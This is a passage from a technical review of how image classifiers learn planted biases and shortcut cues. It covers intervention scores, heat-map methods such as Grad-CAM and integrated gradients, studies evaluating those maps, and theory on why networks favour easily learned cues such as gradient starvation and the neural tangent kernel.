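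score = (1/n) × (|slope at step 1| + … + |slope at step n|)

A score of 0.01 means that the output moves by about one percentage point per step. The motivating example is an age classifier. As a young person's hair turns from brown to grey, the output for "old" may rise, but it may fall again when the hair turns white, because white is a fashionable dye colour. If the outputs were 0.1, 0.4, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, comparing only the first and last would give an effect of zero, even though the output moves by 0.3 at each step.

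An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), works out how its score relates to the causal concept effect. If the property has only two states, the score for one picture is the absolute difference between the two outputs. Opposite effects in different pictures then no longer cancel, but the score doesn't show which class the property favours. Random variation in the output also increases the score. Penzel and Denzler therefore shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and check whether the real order gives an unusual score.

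The researchers tested the method by planting a fur-colour bias. They trained one network on dark cats and light dogs, another on light cats and dark dogs, and a third on an unbiased mixture. When they darkened the fur of one light dog, both biased networks changed their classification, while the unbiased one still classified it as a dog. Yet the scores were surprisingly similar, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. Averaging over all the test pictures of dark cats separated the networks more clearly, with scores of 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one, so a score from a single picture is weak evidence of a learned bias.

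Penzel and Denzler conclude that the biased networks disregarded the animal in the picture of the dog, but the networks didn't do this for every picture. According to the 2025 version, the network trained on dark cats and light dogs classified 45.8 percent of the pictures correctly when the colours were reversed. A network that used only fur colour would have classified almost none correctly.

They also compared their score with six heat-map methods at predicting whether an edit would change a network's answer. For the two biased networks, their score was right 84.3 and 82.2 percent of the time, and no heat-map method exceeded 68 percent. The comparison somewhat favored their score because it uses the outputs on the edited pictures, and those outputs determine whether the answer changes.

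The method also works without an editing model. Some photographs of harmless moles contain colourful patches, and Penzel and Denzler trained classifiers on skin pictures in which half of the harmless moles had one. They then blended patches into pictures of melanomas, gradually increasing the patches' opacity. The score was 0.00531 for a ResNet18 trained with patches and 0.00061 for one trained without them, and the biased network came to classify the melanomas as harmless. Three other network designs showed the same difference. This is good evidence that the biased networks rely on the patches, because the edit is simple and visible and each network can be compared with one of the same design trained without patches.

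The measured effect of a property can change during training. The researchers trained networks to tell young faces from old ones and, after each pass through the data, measured the effect of greying the hair in a picture of a young person. In one network design, the effect rose and fell sharply even late in training, although the network classified the unedited picture correctly after every pass. Measuring a single picture at the end of training could therefore show a strong effect or almost none, depending on when training stopped.

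## Heat maps and concept scores as evidence

An attribution map, or heat map, scores every pixel in a picture by its supposed importance to the network's answer. Making one requires only the network and the picture, whereas an experimenter who wants to measure the effect of an edit first has to decide what to edit. If a network recognises bamboo forests by the dogs in them, the map for a bamboo forest should be hottest on the dog. Researchers use heat maps to check for cues they already suspect and to look for cues nobody has thought of.

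### Making a heat map

Most methods rely on a gradient, the slope of the network's score for a class when something else changes slightly. Grad-CAM takes the slope at the last convolutional layer, where each grid of activity, or feature map, records where one pattern occurs in the picture. It averages the slope over all positions in a feature map to get that map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

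wₖ = average over positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ

heat(p) = max(0, w₁A₁(p) + w₂A₂(p) + …)

Here y is the class score, Aₖ is feature map k, and p is a position. Suppose a network has one feature map for umbrellas and one for stoves, with weights of 0.6 and 0.2 for "kitchen". If each map has a value of 5 at its object's position and zero elsewhere, the heat is 3 on the umbrella and 1 on the stove. Grad-CAM stretches the last layer's coarse grid, often 7 by 7, to the size of the picture, so the heat spills over the edges of small objects.

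Integrated gradients scores the pixels directly. It addresses a problem with plain slopes, which is that outputs level off. Suppose the output for "kitchen" rises from 0 to 1 as an umbrella brightens from black to half brightness, and then stays at 1. At full brightness the slope is zero, so a plain gradient map leaves the umbrella cold, although the output depends on it entirely. Integrated gradients instead averages the slope along a path from a baseline picture x′, usually black, to the real picture x:

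heat of pixel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path

In the example, the slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope and the umbrella's heat are both 1. The heat of all the pixels adds up to the difference in output between the picture and the baseline. The choice of baseline can hide a cue, though. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the letters of a black date stamp would get no heat even if the network relied on them.

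### Measuring the heat on the cue

Schaaf, de Mitri and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification*, used two measures of how much heat falls on a cue. Relevance mass accuracy is the cue's share of the heat:

share of heat = heat inside the cue's area / heat in the whole picture

In the kitchen example, the umbrella's share is 3/(3 + 1), or 75 percent. Relevance rank accuracy takes the K hottest pixels in the picture, where K is the number of pixels the cue covers, and calculates what share of them lie on the cue. The two measures can differ a lot. If a map has mild heat all over the ball and enough small, hotter peaks elsewhere, the ball can have a large share of the heat but few of the hottest pixels.

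Neither number means much without a comparison. If the heat were spread evenly over the picture, a ball covering 5 percent of it would get 5 percent of the heat, and a cat filling half of it would get 50 percent. A twin network trained without the bias is a better comparison, because the ball and the cat cover the same areas for both networks.

### Checking the network before the map

Even when the experimenter knows where the cue is, the correct map depends on what the network learned. The map should mark the ball if the network relies on it, and only the cat if the network ignores the ball.

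If an experimenter plants a ball in the training images and concludes that a heat map method works because it highlights the ball, they have assumed that the network learned the bias. Using the same heat map as proof that the network learned it would be circular. A planted bias can validate a heat map only after another test, such as removing the cue, has shown that the network relies on it.

### Balls, cats and apple trees

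Schaaf and colleagues ran such a test first. They added a ball at a random position to every picture of a cat, without covering the cat, and left the pictures of dogs alone. Their second dataset had five kinds of fruit pasted on backgrounds such as plates, desks and apple trees. In the biased version, apples appeared only on apple trees, and in the unbiased version, all the fruits appeared on varied backgrounds. The ball takes up a small part of the picture, while the tree spreads over the whole picture.

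They fine-tuned two network designs, EfficientNet-B0 and the older MobileNetV1, on each version, which gave eight networks.

| Accuracy on test pictures | EfficientNet, biased | EfficientNet, twin | MobileNet, biased | MobileNet, twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats with balls, and dogs | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Cats without balls, and dogs | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Fruits, apples only on trees | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
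| Fruits, varied backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The biased EfficientNet's score fell from 0.99 to 0.74 without the ball, while its twin scored 0.97 either way. This is good evidence that the biased network relied on the ball, though not entirely. If the two classes were equally large and the dogs were unaffected, it still recognised about half of the cats without a ball. On the fruits, both biased networks lost 20 points or slightly more. Apples make up a fifth of the pictures, so the loss is about as large as the whole apple class. The networks may have missed nearly every apple away from a tree, or missed some and also mistaken other fruits on trees for apples.

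Schaaf and colleagues then made heat maps with four methods: Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, Score-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Score-CAM weights the feature maps by their effect on the score instead of by gradients. LRP divides the score among the units of each layer in turn, back to the pixels. They widened each target area by half, because Grad-CAM and Score-CAM produce blurry maps, and used only pictures that the network had classified correctly.

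The cat received about 0.7 to 0.9 of the heat in the unbiased twins but only 0.2 to 0.5 in the biased networks, while the ball's share rose from at most about 0.1 to between 0.3 and 0.8. The dog's share hardly changed. All four methods showed the shift towards the ball in both designs, and it was larger in EfficientNet, which had also lost more accuracy without the ball. On the fruits, the apple's share of the heat was about 50 percentage points lower in the biased EfficientNet than in its twin.

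The two measures ranked the methods differently. Grad-CAM often put the largest share of heat on the right object but did poorly when only the hottest pixels counted. Score-CAM did the opposite on the fruits. Integrated gradients and LRP were the most consistent.

A further test produced a more serious disagreement. Schaaf and colleagues replaced small regions of each picture with random values, starting with the hottest, and measured how far the network's output fell on average over 100 steps. If a map marks what matters, the output should fall quickly. These are the results for EfficientNet:

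| Average fall in output | Biased, cats | Biased, dogs | Twin, cats | Twin, dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Score-CAM | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| LRP | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Erasing regions in random order gave 0.04 for both networks. For the biased network's cat pictures, the maps from integrated gradients and LRP identified the pixels that decided the answer, and the other two maps barely did. For its dog pictures, most of the heat lay on the dog, yet erasing the hot pixels changed nothing. Schaaf and colleagues suggest that the network relied almost entirely on the ball. It would then answer "dog" whenever it detected no ball, so erasing parts of a dog would not change the answer. The unbiased network showed the reverse pattern. Most of the heat on a cat picture lay on the cat, but erasing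 it had almost no effect, so that network seems to have relied on detecting dogs and answered "cat" by default. A heat map can therefore look sensible even for a class that the network chooses by default.

The apple results are harder to interpret. In the biased networks, erasing the hottest regions of an apple picture did less harm than erasing random ones. Schaaf and colleagues conclude that the networks used the whole tree background, which small erasures can't destroy, and that all the maps detected this. But if a map ranked the background correctly, erasing regions in its order should do more harm than erasing them at random, unless scattered damage disrupts a tree more than concentrated damage does. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that the results of such tests depend on the size of the erased regions, what replaces them, and which class's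 output the experimenter measures.

### Yang and Kim's three measures

Yang and Kim compared maps between pairs of networks or pairs of pictures whose relative reliance they already knew from accuracy tests. They scaled the heat to run from 0 to 1. For a network f and a picture x, they wrote g(f, x) for the average heat per pixel in the object's region, and G(f) for the average of g(f, x) over correctly classified pictures.

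The model contrast score compares a network f₁ that relies on the object more with a network f₂ that relies on it less:

model contrast = G(f₁) − G(f₂)

For example, f₁ can classify the objects and f₂ the scenes in the same images. Subtracting matters because otherwise a method that assigns zero heat to every pixel would score well whenever an object should have little heat.

The input dependence rate uses the scene network alone. Pasted objects didn't help this network, and removing them raised its confidence in 86.7 percent of the pictures it had classified correctly. The object should therefore get less heat than the scenery it covers:

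input dependence = share of pictures where g(with object) < g(without object)

A randomly chosen region gives about 50 percent.

The input independence rate tests whether a map stays the same when the network's output does. Yang and Kim started from the pixels of a dog and adjusted them slightly until adding the patch δ left the network's class scores almost unchanged. The patch still looked like a dog. Then they counted how often the heat in that region changed by less than a tenth:

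input independence = share of pictures where |g(x + δ) − g(x)| / g(x) < 0.1

TCAV, the concept score described in the previous section, had the highest model contrast, closely followed by Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of a picture, came next. The other two measures don't apply to TCAV because it scores a whole class instead of one picture. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on those measures. Most of the other methods put much more heat on the useless dog in over 80 percent of the pictures. Yang and Kim think methods that multiply the gradient by the picture, as integrated gradients does, are especially prone to this because anything bright in the picture then shows up in the map.

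The plain gradient did well on both tests for false alarms but had low contrast between networks. A map that never changed would have perfect input independence but no model contrast, so one measure isn't enough to choose a method. Across the networks with dogs in one to ten kinds of place, TCAV and Grad-CAM also followed the accuracy drop most closely. But that drop looked like a step, and a heat measure that declined smoothly could correlate well with it and still miss the step.

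### Naming what the heat falls on

A heat map marks pixels, but a person still has to identify what they show. Balayn and colleagues asked people to draw boxes around the hot areas of SmoothGrad maps and name what was in them, such as "hour" or "yellow". For each name, they then used Cramér's V to measure how strongly its presence in the hot areas was associated with the network's answer, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

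The method recovered every kind of planted text. When only the men's pictures carried a time, "hour" and "minute" scored 0.93. When the dates were white for women and yellow for men, "yellow" scored 0.94 and "white" 0.83. In the two versions that required combining a time with a city name or a colour, the best combinations scored 0.5 and 0.6. Those scores are about as high as possible, because a combination that occurs in half of one class and never in the other would score only 0.58 even if it were recorded perfectly, apart from sampling variation.

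For the networks trained on men facing the camera and women facing away, the hot areas of the heat maps contained necks, cheeks and jaws for men, and hair for women. The networks trained without a planted bias mainly used hair length. Irrelevant concepts scored below 0.2, though "coat" reached 0.19 in one version because coats were next to the text. ACE, which automatically groups similar image patches, mostly returned colours and was harder to interpret.

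For this test, the researchers named the hot areas themselves, knowing what they had planted. A larger problem is that Cramér's V would be high even if the networks had ignored the stamps, provided the maps tended to highlight printed text anyway. Both classes had stamps, but each planted time, colour or combination appeared in only one class, so maps that marked every stamp would still produce a strong association between, say, "hour" and the men. Training accuracy can't rule this out, but testing the networks on held-out pictures with the stamps removed could have.

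### Shared patterns inside the network

Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018), in *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, looked for biases inside networks that name several attributes of one picture, such as "smiling" and "black hair". They approximated each attribute's score as a weighted sum of one layer's activity and kept only the weights at positions that mattered across many pictures. For two attributes with weight vectors v₁ and v₂, they then calculated

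similarity = (v₁ · v₂) / (‖v₁‖ ‖v₂‖)

A similarity of 1 means the network uses the same patterns for both attributes, and 0 means it uses unrelated ones. A network should recognize smiling from the mouth and black hair from the hair, so their similarity should be near 0. Zhang and colleagues labelled several hundred such pairs by common sense and measured how far each network departed from the expected similarity.

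To test the method, they planted biases in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and SUN, a collection of scene photographs with labelled attributes. They chose random pairs of attributes and removed between a quarter and all of the pictures that had one attribute without the other. They then trained 70 networks on the altered datasets. Stronger biases in the data usually produced larger departures inside the network, but not in proportion. A small bias between heavy makeup and a pointed nose had a huge effect, while a small bias between being male and having an oval face had little effect.

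Zhang and colleagues had better outside evidence for a network trained on the original CelebA pictures. They used the departures to predict which combinations of attributes the network would get wrong. Accuracy was 33.6 points lower than on ordinary pictures for the five combinations ranked highest by this method, and 13.7 points lower for five chosen by their rarity in the training data. The internal measure therefore contained information about errors that the counts did not.

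The network could have a low error rate on an attribute and still rely on the wrong part of the face. Its error rate for lipstick was only 8.1 percent, compared with an average of 11.1 percent across all attributes, yet lipstick was among the four attributes with the largest departures. The heat map for one face marked areas away from the mouth. When the researchers covered the mouth or pasted in a different one, the lipstick score hardly changed. These edits are stronger evidence than the heat map, though the map indicated where to make them.

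### Birds in the sky and dogs in the bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether heat maps would alert someone to a bias in practice. They trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs, with the birds pasted on photographs of the sky and the dogs on photographs of a bamboo forest. The backgrounds came from the Places dataset. When given backgrounds with no animal, the network chose the class paired with the background 97 percent of the time. It had therefore learned the backgrounds, although this test did not measure how it would classify a dog in the sky.

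They made heat maps with 15 methods and compared each map with an ideal one that had all its heat on the background. They used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.1.

All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against a second standard, which weighted the ideal map by the heat map of the background alone. But a method can score well on this standard just by producing similar maps with and without the animal. VarGrad, one of the SmoothGrad variants, scored 0.98 on the second standard and 0.075 on the first. The maps generally marked the background, but the higher scores overstate how well they did so.

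In the 2020 paper, Adebayo and colleagues also tested what the maps depend on by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the final layer. For several methods that alter the rules for passing gradients backwards, including guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed when the upper layers became random, even though this removed most of what the network had learned. Such maps are therefore poor evidence of what a network learned.

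### Heat on cues that the network ignores

In their 2022 paper, Adebayo and colleagues measured false alarms directly. By adding a tag to pictures and counting switched answers, as described earlier, they had established which networks relied on it. They then made maps of tagged pictures for both kinds of network and compared them with an ideal map that marked only the tag. The similarities were as follows, with the network that relied on the tag first in each pair:

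| Method | Bone age | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

A useful method would score high when the network had learned the tag and low when it had ignored it. On the dog breeds, the gap between the two scores was at most 0.07, and the plain gradient marked the tag slightly more clearly for the network that ignored it. Guided backpropagation was best at detecting a learned tag but also gave the most false alarms. A highlighted tag on a single map from one network is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the tag.

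The methods did even worse when the planted cue was a blurred background, which has no distinct shape to mark. TCAV detected tags and stripes when the user tested for them by name, and gave fewer false alarms, but it also did poorly on the blur.

A more recent experiment suggests why false alarms are so common. *Feature salience* (2026) put a watermark on pictures of dogs and compared networks trained in three ways. In the training data, the watermark either predicted the class, appeared equally in both classes, or never appeared. All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases. The maps resembled the output of a Laplace filter, a simple formula that finds edges without using a network. Subtracting the map of the same picture without the watermark made the problem worse, because it left almost nothing in the map but the watermark.

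Even networks trained without watermarks produced heat maps that highlighted them, which is strong evidence against inferring that a network relies on a cue just because its map highlights it. This also matters for Balayn and colleagues' stamps, which are sharp-edged text. The concern is weaker for Schaaf and colleagues' ball, which got little heat in the unbiased twins. Those twins were also trained without the cue, so its shape, the methods or the way of measuring may explain the difference.

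### What people conclude from the maps

In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to act as testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with the network's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. For a normal network, the median rating was 4 with plain gradients or SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For the network trained on biased backgrounds, the median fell to 2 with plain gradients or SmoothGrad but stayed at 3 with integrated gradients. Most testers noticed that the maps didn't mark what they expected, but some still recommended the biased network. They more firmly rejected networks with other faults, such as wrong training labels, mainly because the answers were wrong.

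A biased network usually gives right answers on pictures like its training data, so a tester who judges it by its answers has no reason to reject it. In the 2022 study, which had 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues told half of the groups about possible false cues. They compared giving no explanation with giving one of three kinds: SmoothGrad, TCAV, or a ranking of training pictures by their influence on an answer. Among people who hadn't been warned, the biased network got a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with each kind of explanation, so the explanations made people less confident in it but didn't lead them to reject it. Among those who had been warned, the median was still 4 with no explanation and was 3 with SmoothGrad or influential training pictures. Only TCAV led them to reject the network, with a median of 2.

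Uninformative maps can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study in which people learned to predict a classifier's answers. One group received maps of whatever stood out visually in each picture, regardless of the classifier, and predicted the answers less well than people who had no maps. If many attribution maps resemble edge filters, a user who trusts them may also predict a classifier less well than someone without maps.

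### Estimating how strong a bias is

Someone who has found a bias also needs to know whether it is strong enough to matter. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, trained five networks to tell doctors from nurses. They varied the share of men among the doctors from 100% to 0%, and reversed the proportions among the nurses. For each network, they counted how many of 200 Grad-CAM maps highlighted the face, head or hair instead of, say, a stethoscope. They also computed TCAV scores for "man" and "woman".

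| Men : women among doctors | Accuracy gap (points) | Maps on face or hair (percent) | TCAV difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 19.4 | 19 | 44.0 |
| 3 : 1 | 3.7 | 20 | 37.5 |
| 1 : 1 | 4.0 | 16 | 6.5 |
| 1 : 3 | 9.2 | 18 | 32.5 |
| 0 : 1 | 25.9 | 19 | 34.5 |

The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women, averaged over the two jobs. For the balanced network, Tong and Kagal report 2.0, but their accuracies for the four groups give 4.0. The share of suspicious maps barely changed. The 3-point difference between the balanced network and the all-male version is smaller than its standard error of about 4 points. Someone who saw only the balanced network's maps would find faces highlighted in one picture out of six and might well conclude that the network was biased.

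TCAV separated the balanced network from the other four, but it didn't measure the degree of bias. The 3 : 1 network had a higher score than the 0 : 1 network, although its accuracy gap was only a seventh as large. A strong bias can also hide a weaker one from someone who relies on heat maps. Tong and Kagal trained a network on images of basketball and volleyball players that were biased in both sex and jersey colour. Most of the network's maps marked the jersey, which made the effect of sex hard to estimate.

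*Hide and Seek* (2026) tested concept scores in a similar way, using coloured blocks. Each class had its own colour, and the share of training pictures with a block ranged from none to all. As networks rely more on the block, they should rely less on real concepts such as hair, and their accuracy on pictures without blocks should fall. A good concept score would fall with that accuracy. On celebrity faces, the scores from one established method, PCBM, tended to rise as accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.84. They rose sharply when every training picture had a block, although the network could then no longer classify pictures without one. On a second dataset the correlation was −0.28, too weak to distinguish from chance.

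### Checking a suspected cue

Defenders of heat maps usually argue that the maps work better when the user already suspects a particular cue. Adebayo and colleagues accept this for cues that people can see. They advise making maps of pictures that contain the suspected cue, for the class associated with it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, gives an example in which every training picture of a car has a white square in the corner. When the square was present, the hottest point fell on it in 96 percent of plain gradient maps and 100 percent of Grad-CAM maps. On pictures without a square, the hottest point still fell on the empty corner in 56 percent of plain gradient maps and 92 percent of Grad-CAM maps. The textbook concludes that maps can reveal a shortcut, but "only if you know to check".

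A weakness of this defence is that a user who suspects the white square can cover it, or add it to a picture of a ship, and see whether the answer changes. This takes little effort and tests reliance directly, while a map of the same picture may give a false alarm. Maps are more useful when the suspected cue is hard to edit or there are too many candidates to try. They can narrow the search, and an edit can then confirm or reject the cues they highlight. For cues that the user doesn't suspect, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) suggested, contrary to Adebayo and colleagues, that some explanations may be effective, and proposed a common score for comparing different kinds of explanation at this task.

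Since 2025, several teams have moved from judging single maps to comparing many. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines heat maps with outlines of the objects in each picture and summarises the results over a dataset. In tests on ImageNet pictures with planted cues, this method revealed shortcuts that affected only a small fraction of pictures and barely changed accuracy. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by heat, and tests statistically whether the ranking differs between networks. Comparing networks is useful because heat that comes only from a cue's sharp edges should appear in all of them.

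*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* draws heat maps over the training images that most influenced a prediction. In one test, a patch added to training images of dogs caused a network to misclassify ships with the same patch. The paper measured what share of the hottest tenth of pixels fell inside the patch, and this share rose as the patch became more common in the dog images. The misclassifications had already shown that the network relied on the patch, so the maps could be checked against a known result.

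These methods improve on inspecting pictures one at a time, but the 2026 watermark experiment shows that a single cue highlighted in a heat map is still weak evidence that a network learned a planted bias. A consistent difference in heat between a biased network and its twin is considerably stronger evidence, especially if the difference disappears when the experimenter weakens the bias in the training data.

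## Why some planted biases are learned and others ignored

A network can rely on one planted cue and ignore another that predicts the label equally well. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, showed both outcomes using a single correlation. They gave each handwritten digit its typical colour in 99 percent of the training pictures. They trained some networks to name the digit, so that colour was the cue, and others to name the colour, so that the digit was the cue. They did the same with CIFAR10 photographs, pairing each type of object with a type of image corruption. The test pictures contained every combination equally often.

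| Network names | Cue | Accuracy after biased training (percent) | Accuracy after unbiased training (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Digit | 99.97 | 100.0 |
| Digit | Colour | 50.3 | 96.4 |
| Corruption | Object | 98.3 | 99.6 |
| Object | Corruption | 22.7 | 80.0 |

Colour misled networks trained to identify digits, but the digits hardly affected networks trained to identify colours. The correlation between colour and digit was equally strong in both tasks, so its strength can't explain the difference. Nam and colleagues conclude that a planted bias does harm only when the cue is easier to learn than the feature the label describes.

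When the cue is easier to learn than the intended feature, its strength matters a great deal. The digit networks scored 77.6 percent when the colour was typical in 95 percent of the training pictures, and 35.3 percent when it was typical in 99.5 percent. *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022) reports a sharp change in a similar experiment. The networks learned to recognise the digits when the correlation was weaker, but at 99.9 percent their accuracy on digits fell to 10 percent and their answers almost always followed the colour.

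### Predictivity and availability

Saying that a cue is "easier to learn" explains little if the only evidence is that networks learn it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore made data in which they could separately set a feature's predictivity (how often it points to the right label) and its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input) before training.

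Each of their examples starts as two numbers, z_s for the cue and z_c for the genuine feature. The sign of each number points to one of two classes, and its predictivity is the probability that it points to the right one. They then spread the two numbers over an input x of 100 numbers:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c set the scales of the two features. Raising α_s makes the cue a larger part of the input but doesn't make it more accurate.

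Even an ideal classifier relies somewhat on an informative cue. To measure a network's excess reliance, Hermann and colleagues scored how much more closely its predictions followed the cue than the genuine feature, then subtracted the ideal classifier's score.

The genuine feature was right 90 percent of the time. When the cue was equally predictive but more available, the networks relied on it too much. They did so even when the cue was right only 85 percent of the time but had 64 times the genuine feature's scale. This over-reliance grew with the number of layers. It was smaller in linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, than in networks that also use a nonlinear step such as the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

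Hermann and colleagues found the same effect with pictures. They trained a ResNet18 on images of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network relied too much on the circle when it was larger than the square, even if the circle was less predictive. On pictures from Waterbirds, making the background more predictive lowered accuracy for birds on mismatched backgrounds much faster than it would for an ideal classifier. Enlarging the birds, cutting patches out of the background or turning it grey raised that accuracy again. Pasting in a larger dog may therefore make a network learn a cue it would otherwise ignore, even if the cue predicts the label equally well at both sizes.

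### Two weights and a few training steps

A model with only two weights shows how a classifier can learn an available cue faster than a more reliable one. Suppose logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, has to tell kitchens from offices using two numbers per picture. The umbrella number has size 4 and points to the right room in 95 percent of the pictures, while the furniture number has size 1 and is always right.

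Training changes each weight in proportion to the input and to the error, which is 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct room. Let e be the error on ordinary pictures and e′ the error on the exceptions, where the umbrella points to the wrong room. With a step size of 0.2, each step makes these changes:

change in umbrella weight = 0.2 × 4 × (0.95e − 0.05e′)

change in furniture weight = 0.2 × 1 × (0.95e + 0.05e′)

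Both weights start at zero and both errors start at 0.5, so the first step adds 0.36 to the umbrella weight and 0.10 to the furniture weight. The last column shows how the furniture weight would grow in a dataset without umbrellas.

| Step | Umbrella weight | Furniture weight | Error, ordinary pictures | Error, exceptions | Furniture weight without umbrellas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
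| 1 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

By step 4, learning the umbrella has reduced the error on ordinary pictures to 0.08, which leaves little error to increase the furniture weight. The next step adds 0.024 to that weight, compared with 0.082 in the dataset without umbrellas. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls this gradient starvation and describes it for features that differ in how often they occur. Learning the frequent features reduces the error that would have driven learning of the rare ones.

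At step 10 the model gets every exception wrong. Because their error is high, the exceptions now push the umbrella weight down and the furniture weight up. The umbrella weight stops growing around step 15, at about 0.65. After about 120 steps the furniture outweighs the umbrella, and the model gets every picture right.

This recovery depends entirely on the exceptions, the training pictures in which the umbrella predicts the wrong label. Without them, the umbrella's weight grows four times as fast as the furniture weight at every step. Its input is also four times as large, so it contributes sixteen times as much to the score as the furniture does, however long training lasts. The recovery can also fail if the model can memorise the exceptions, as in Bayat and colleagues' experiment.

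*Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a network with 500 hidden units trained to sort points on a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. With the points shifted slightly so that a line could separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Neither longer training nor weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, changed this.

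Nam and colleagues saw the early part of this pattern in real networks. When the cue was easy to learn, the error on exceptions first rose and began to fall only once the error on ordinary pictures was near zero. When the cue was harder to learn than the intended feature, both errors fell almost together.

### Wide networks and their leading patterns

Training speeds can be worked out exactly for very wide networks, using the neural tangent kernel. This is a formula for how much a training step on one picture changes the output for another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output across the pictures, and training fits each pattern at its own speed. If a pattern has eigenvalue λ and the learning rate is η, the share of its error that remains after time t is

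e^(−ηλt)

If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the error on the first has fallen by 99 percent when the error on the second has fallen by 37 percent.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) applies this to shortcuts. The paper assumes a linear network and data that form round clusters, with most examples in clusters that have the cue. It proves that patterns aligned with the larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner.

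They also prove that these patterns can keep a larger influence after training ends. If the centres of the clusters lie in perpendicular directions and the network minimises squared error, the weight on a cluster's direction has size

πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1 and clusters with 45 and 5 percent of the data. If the clusters have no spread, both weights are 1. If v is 0.2, the weights are 0.69 and 0.20. The spread therefore determines whether the rarer clusters have less influence in the end.

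This result does not contradict a theorem by Hermann and colleagues, who prove that linear networks have no bias towards the more available feature. They assume very little spread within each class, and in that case Lim and colleagues' two weights are equal. They also change the scale of a feature, whereas Lim and colleagues change how many examples have it. The theorem is also consistent with the umbrella example, another linear model, because it describes the model after training and the umbrella's advantage was temporary.

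Hermann and colleagues prove that a trained two-layer ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A cue that is right 85 percent of the time therefore outweighs a feature that is right 90 percent of the time once the cue's scale is about 1.24 times the feature's. The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation, and its assumption of little spread fits poorly with features that are wrong 10 or 15 percent of the time, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the figure of 1.24.

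Lim and colleagues have only experimental evidence for more complex networks. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA and found that a "shortcut label" matched the leading eigenfunctions better than the true label did. But they chose the shortcut label by examining the network's answers on test pictures, so they already knew that the network followed it. Their experiment with small patches on handwritten digits is more convincing because they set the patch size themselves. As the patch grew from one pixel to 7 by 7, it matched the leading eigenfunctions more closely.

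### A simple cue and a signal that needs two inputs

Kernel theory treats the network's features as fixed, but real networks develop new ones during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse this process under stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual batch-by-batch training. Their inputs are lists of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers are equal, a rule known as XOR. Neither number predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number is the cue, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples.

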